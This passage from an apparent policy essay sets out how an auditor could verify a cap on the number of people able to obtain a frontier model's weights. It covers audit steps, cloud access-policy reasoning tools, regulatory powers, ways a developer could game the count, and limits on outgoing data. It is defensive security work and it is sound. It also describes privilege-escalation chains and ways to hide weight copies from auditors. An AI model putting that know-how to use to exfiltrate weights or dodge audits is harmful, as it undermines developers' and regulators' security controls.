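The count also depends on the targets and the time window. If a forgotten research server holds a late checkpoint and 30 other people can read that checkpoint, the count rises from 22 to 52. If four administrators leave during the quarter and four others replace them, at most 22 people can obtain the weights alone at any moment, but 26 can do so at some point in the quarter.

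A usable rule might allow no more than 25 people on any day, including contractors and suppliers' staff, to be able to obtain a usable copy of a covered model, alone or with one accomplice. The count would be made under a named version of the edge rules. The repaired developer would fail, with a count of 82. It could comply by requiring three engineers to take part in each pipeline change, which would reduce the count to 22, or by letting only three engineers change the pipeline, which would reduce it to exactly 25.

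### An audit in six steps

At each step of an audit, a developer could leave something out by mistake or on purpose.

1. Fix the definitions. Before anyone calculates a count, the regulator publishes which models and copies the cap covers, whose staff count, the coalition size, the edge rules and the time window. A developer that helps to write these could leave out compressed copies, late checkpoints or contractors. If it could reopen the definitions after seeing its count, it could remove whichever rule had made it fail.
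2. Inventory the copies. The auditor compares the developer's list of weight stores with records that exist for other reasons, such as storage bills, backup schedules and logs of large transfers. A copy of a frontier model is large enough that it should leave traces there. An honest developer may have forgotten a researcher's copy. A dishonest one could keep a copy in a cloud account it doesn't mention, so the auditor should ask the cloud company for every account the developer pays for.
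3. Collect the configuration. The auditor runs her own collection program on the cloud accounts, the company directory, the code-hosting service and the build systems, instead of accepting a summary. The developer could forget a system, or give her program an account that can't see certain folders. She should report anything the program can't read as a gap, and never assume that nobody can reach it. No program will show who knows a shared password or has a key to the server room, so she also has to interview staff.
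4. Compute the count. She uses personnel and contractor records to link accounts to people, then runs the search. The developer could label someone's second account as a service account, or claim that a firewall blocks a route. She should keep the route in the graph until the developer demonstrates the block.
5. Test a sample of paths. She tries some of the routes in the graph and looks for others from accounts that the count leaves out. A developer that chose the sample could steer her toward its best-protected systems, or give her a test system with stricter settings than the real one. She should choose the routes herself and compare the test system's settings with those she collected.
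6. Repeat without notice. A developer that knows the date can remove permissions the day before and restore them the day after. Besides arriving unannounced, the auditor should read the logs of permission changes since her last visit. A dishonest developer might edit the logs, so each entry should go straight to storage that its administrators can't alter.

### What a high or low count proves

An auditor can prove that a developer has exceeded the cap even if her records are incomplete, because any routes she missed could only add people to the count. Confirming that 26 people can obtain the weights is enough. She may need to test only one route. At the unrepaired developer, for example, she could submit an ordinary job that sends out a harmless test file with the same protections as the weights. If all 85 job submitters have the same permissions, one successful test shows that all 85 have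 a route.

A route open to only one unlisted person would raise the count from 22 to 23, which is still within the cap. But it would show that the developer's figure was wrong and give the auditor a reason to look for more.

A low count proves much less. It shows only that no more than 25 people have a route in this graph, given the records, edge rules and list of copies used to build it. Even if that is true, a hundred people could still be able to reach a copy the auditor doesn't know about.

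Random testing helps when a hidden route is open to many people. Suppose the developer reports 22 people and claims to have made both repairs, but has made neither, so 113 of the 878 employees outside the count have a route. If testers work from accounts set up like those of 20 employees chosen at random from the 878, the chance that at least one has a route is about 94 percent. But if only four of the 878 have a route, which is still enough to break the cap, the chance falls to about 9 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would mean testing about 460 accounts. Even these figures assume that testers always find a route when an account has one.

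### What automated reasoning can prove

For one part of the problem, the written policies of a cloud service, a program can replace sampling with proof. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built a tool called Zelkova for this purpose. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how it translates a policy into a logical formula about who is asking, what they want to do and which resource they want to use. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the policy's "allow" statements and D₁, D₂ and so on are its "deny" statements, then:

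request allowed = (A₁ or A₂ or …) and not (D₁ or D₂ or …)

Zelkova's basic operation is to check whether one policy permits anything that another doesn't. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a university course keeps its exam and the answers in one folder. One policy lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both files. Another lets everyone read the whole folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that the second policy permits everything the first does. The first doesn't permit everything the second does, because the second blocks only students from the answers and so lets any stranger read them.

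An auditor could use the same check on a weight store. She would write a policy that lets only the approved identities read the weights, then use Zelkova to check whether the store's real policy permits anything more. Zelkova would either prove that it doesn't or produce a request that the store's policy allows and hers doesn't. The proof covers every possible request, which testing could not do. In theory such checks can be extremely hard, because policies may contain wildcards that stand for any text, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova resolves 99 percent of real ones in under 160 milliseconds.

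But access often depends on several policies, and Zelkova analyzes them one at a time. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why combining its separate answers can give the wrong result. In the paper's example, an identity called Ace wants to read a photo store that belongs to a different account. The store's policy grants access to Ace's account as a whole, and a policy attached to Ace lets it read the store. AWS allows the request because Ace's account has passed its access on to Ace. But the store's policy never names Ace, so a program that checked each policy separately and required both to permit Ace would leave it out. A count of weight access made this way would miss an identity that can read the weights.

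The tool that Barnett and colleagues built checks the store's policy twice, once for Ace and once for Ace's account:

request allowed = (Ace's policy permits Ace) and (the store's policy permits Ace or permits Ace's account)

A "deny" in any of these checks overrides the result. About 1,500 combinations of policy types and outcomes were run through both the model and the software that actually decides requests. The two gave the same result every time, and the tests exposed two cases missing from AWS's documentation. This is good evidence that the model is right, but not proof, and the tests assumed that Zelkova handles individual policies correctly. Amazon already uses the tool to list every principal that AWS policies allow to reach sensitive data, such as payment and health records.

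In June 2025, AWS (2025) announced a similar check for customers in its IAM Access Analyzer product. The customer selects important resources, and each day the program lists the users and roles in the organization that can access them. According to *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the program evaluates the policies attached to identities and resources together with organization-wide limits, so it avoids the overcounts of programs that ignore those limits. *IAM Access Analyzer findings* says that combining these results with a separate check for outsiders covers "all possible access to a particular resource", but this is true only of access that AWS policies grant at the time of the check.

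If the invented developer keeps its weights in an AWS storage bucket and gives each of the twelve researchers a separate cloud user, Access Analyzer should list the twelve researchers and the three approved machine identities, 15 in total. If the researchers all use one role instead, it should list four identities. It would not report the other 123 people in either case, because none of them has permission to read the bucket. It would confirm that the authorized list is complete but leave the effective count unknown.

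The results also depend on which resources the customer selects. AWS charges for each resource it monitors and does not check a bucket the customer forgets to include. AWS's *InternalAccessAnalysisRuleCriteria* limits the internal check to storage buckets, certain databases and database snapshots. The check does not cover encryption keys, or checkpoints stored on a shared file system or in a snapshot of a server's disk.

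The program also doesn't produce internal findings for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles. The largest organization that Kazdagli and colleagues studied would have been just within that limit. If more than 3,000 principals can access one resource, the customer gets an error instead of a list, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings*. That error would be enough to show that a cap of 25 identities had been exceeded. The program returns a different error when it lacks permission to examine a resource. An auditor who looked only at the list of readers could then wrongly conclude that a store has no readers.

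To find people like Dana, a program has to follow chains of permissions. Xu, Guo and colleagues describe in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* how Amazon does this when it reviews its own services before launch. In their example, one role can take on a second, which can take on a third, and the third can attach new policies to the first. The first role can therefore make itself an administrator, although checking each resource separately would reveal nothing wrong. Their program uses Zelkova to determine which roles can reach which resources, and a second reasoning program to search the resulting graph for dangerous patterns.

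This division of labor would suit an audit of weight access, and it works at a large scale. Xu and colleagues report that their program can analyze more than 600 million resources in 24 hours, and that the teams responsible for the services dismissed fewer than 7 percent of its findings as not useful. The dismissal rate does not measure how many dangerous chains the program missed. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) instead uses a program that explores the sequences of steps an attacker could take. This program found multi-step attacks in setups with tens of accounts and hundreds of resources in under a minute.

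Even with a proof for every edge, someone has to decide which kinds of edge to look for. A proof about AWS policies doesn't cover a help desk that resets passwords in a separate company directory, an engineer who knows a colleague's password, or a technician who can remove a disk.

### What powers an auditor needs

Experience in other industries suggests that developers shouldn't certify their own counts. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven American security regimes, covering nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, payment cards and two kinds of defense contractor. The US health department at first relied mainly on health-care organizations' self-assessments. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.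 The Department of Defense let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some hadn't even set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win a contract.

These failures concerned safeguards that a company can easily check. An effective count is much harder to get right, so an honest developer could sign a statement without knowing it is false.

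Outside audits can fail too. Government inspectors found in 2024 that the health department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organizations protected electronic records. The department also had 30 percent fewer investigators in 2023 than in 2010, even though complaints and incidents had risen substantially. In the payment-card industry, some of the scanning programs used for certification did not consistently detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious unresolved problems received certificates. An audit of weight access could fail in the same ways if the auditor read only the authorized list, or ran a program that had no rules for Dana's and Omar's routes.

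Mitch and colleagues outline three possible regimes for AI developers. A government-enforced regime would include in-person inspections, government penetration tests and protection for whistleblowers. The alternatives, a federal purchasing program and an industry certification scheme, would rely on outside audits and regular vulnerability scans. These scans look for known weaknesses in computer systems and wouldn't detect that Dana can edit a group as part of her job. No program is good at finding copies that appear in no inventory, but whistleblowers could help because a researcher may know about one.

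This evidence doesn't show which regime would protect weights best. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies, and there was too little public data on the security of regulated organizations to tell which approach produced the strongest results. The case against relying on self-certification is better supported, because audits in two industries contradicted self-certified claims.

A law that requires audits or evaluations of AI developers won't necessarily cover access to weights. The European Union's AI Act, for example, introduced evaluation obligations (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*), but an evaluator can learn a lot about what a model does without finding out who could copy it. A general duty to hire a security auditor wouldn't ensure that anyone checks this either, because the auditor could comply by confirming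 that the developer keeps a list of authorized people and reviews it every quarter.

For a cap to be verifiable, the law would have to specify effective access and let the auditor read the configuration of every relevant system, get account records from cloud suppliers, interview staff, test routes to the weights and arrive without notice. It would also have to penalize refusal to cooperate with the auditor. The American electricity industry relied on voluntary reliability standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalize violations.

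### Risks created by the audit

An attack graph could help a thief reach the weights, which is one objection to such audits. The same concern limited what Dunagan and colleagues published. But a developer needs the graph anyway to find and close routes to its own weights, so an audit adds risk mainly by creating more copies of the graph and letting more people see them.

The auditor can avoid most of that risk by doing the calculation at the developer's office, on a computer with no network connection. She would take away the counts, the definitions and a description of any gaps, but no names or routes. She could also take a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the records. The developer would keep the records encrypted, and a later auditor could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed them. The drawback is that the public has to trust the auditor's conclusion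 without seeing the evidence.

The auditor may also become a principal with a route to the weights. Hurel and colleagues studied the similar risks of letting independent evaluators test closed AI models. Their report, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its seven categories of risk include theft of the model, compromise of an evaluator's credentials, and access that persists. They recommend established precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Their study excludes government regulators, but the same precautions would apply to them.

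An auditor counting the people who can obtain a model's weights needs less access than an evaluator studying the model's internal workings. She has to read permissions but not the weights themselves, and she can test routes to the weights with a harmless file. Even read-only access can be dangerous because some settings contain passwords, so her program should record who can read those settings without copying their contents.

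If the auditors can obtain the weights, they should be included in the count. At the repaired developer, three auditors who could each obtain a copy alone would bring the total from 22 to the cap of 25. A fourth would put the developer over the cap.

### How a developer could game the cap

Any fixed limit gives a developer a reason to lower the count without reducing the risk. If the cap applied to accounts, the twelve researchers could share one login, and the count would fall by eleven although nobody had lost access. A cap on people removes this incentive only if the auditor can find out who knows the password. She can interview staff and look for accounts that log in from several people's computers. The rule can also prohibit shared accounts on any route to the weights.

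A developer could also move access from people to machines. Suppose it removes all twelve researchers from the approved group and gives them an AI agent that reads the weights on their instructions. The authorized list would then contain no people. But if the agent will copy the weights wherever a researcher tells it to, all twelve still have effective access, and so does anyone else who can instruct it. An attack graph represents this access correctly if it has an edge from each of those people to the agent.

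A cap on the number of people who can act alone also encourages approval rules that lead to little actual review. If engineers routinely approve each other's changes without reading them, a dishonest engineer may not need an accomplice. The auditor can look for this by checking how quickly people approve changes and how often they reject them.

A cap may also discourage useful work. RAND's SL3 calls for a 45-person security team. If every member could switch off the protections and take a copy of the weights, the team alone would exceed a cap of 25, and the developer might cut its security staff to comply. It would be better to require three people for any change to the protections. The team could then do its job without counting toward a cap on people who can take the weights alone or with one other person.

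### Evidence that doesn't depend on headcount

An auditor could instead check whether a copy of the weights can leave the building. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a hardware limit on outgoing data, which should prevent theft over the network even if the other security measures fail. If the limit works, an auditor assessing the risk of network theft doesn't need to know how many people can run code on the weights inside the building.

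A limit on how much data can leave the enclave is easier to test than a headcount. The limit of ten gigabytes a year in the earlier example is about 2,500 bits per second. If the device spreads the allowance evenly, a one-gigabyte test file should take more than five weeks to get out. An auditor who receives it within an hour has proved that the limit doesn't work. If the file comes out slowly, she still has to check that the enclave has no other connection.

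A similar test applies to interfaces that never release a copy of the weights. The auditor can examine the approved functions and try to extract the weights through them. Suitable hardware could also help confirm that the chips run only approved code. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to have a built-in identity and a way to prove what software they are running, but report that current products don't yet meet all their requirements. For example, memory protection and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a secure area in the computer's main processor, whereas the draft standard would require the AI chip to protect itself.

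These limits protect only the copies of the weights kept behind them. Thiergart and colleagues designed their isolated network for training, research and internal use, so it wouldn't protect a copy in an ordinary data center that serves the public. Such a copy has to send out a great deal of text, so a limit of 2,500 bits per second would make the service useless.

The auditor still has to count the people who can get around the limit, including anyone who can replace the device that enforces it, approve a transfer on physical storage or make a copy outside the enclave. But fewer people can probably do these things than can run code on the weights, so the auditor would have fewer routes to check.
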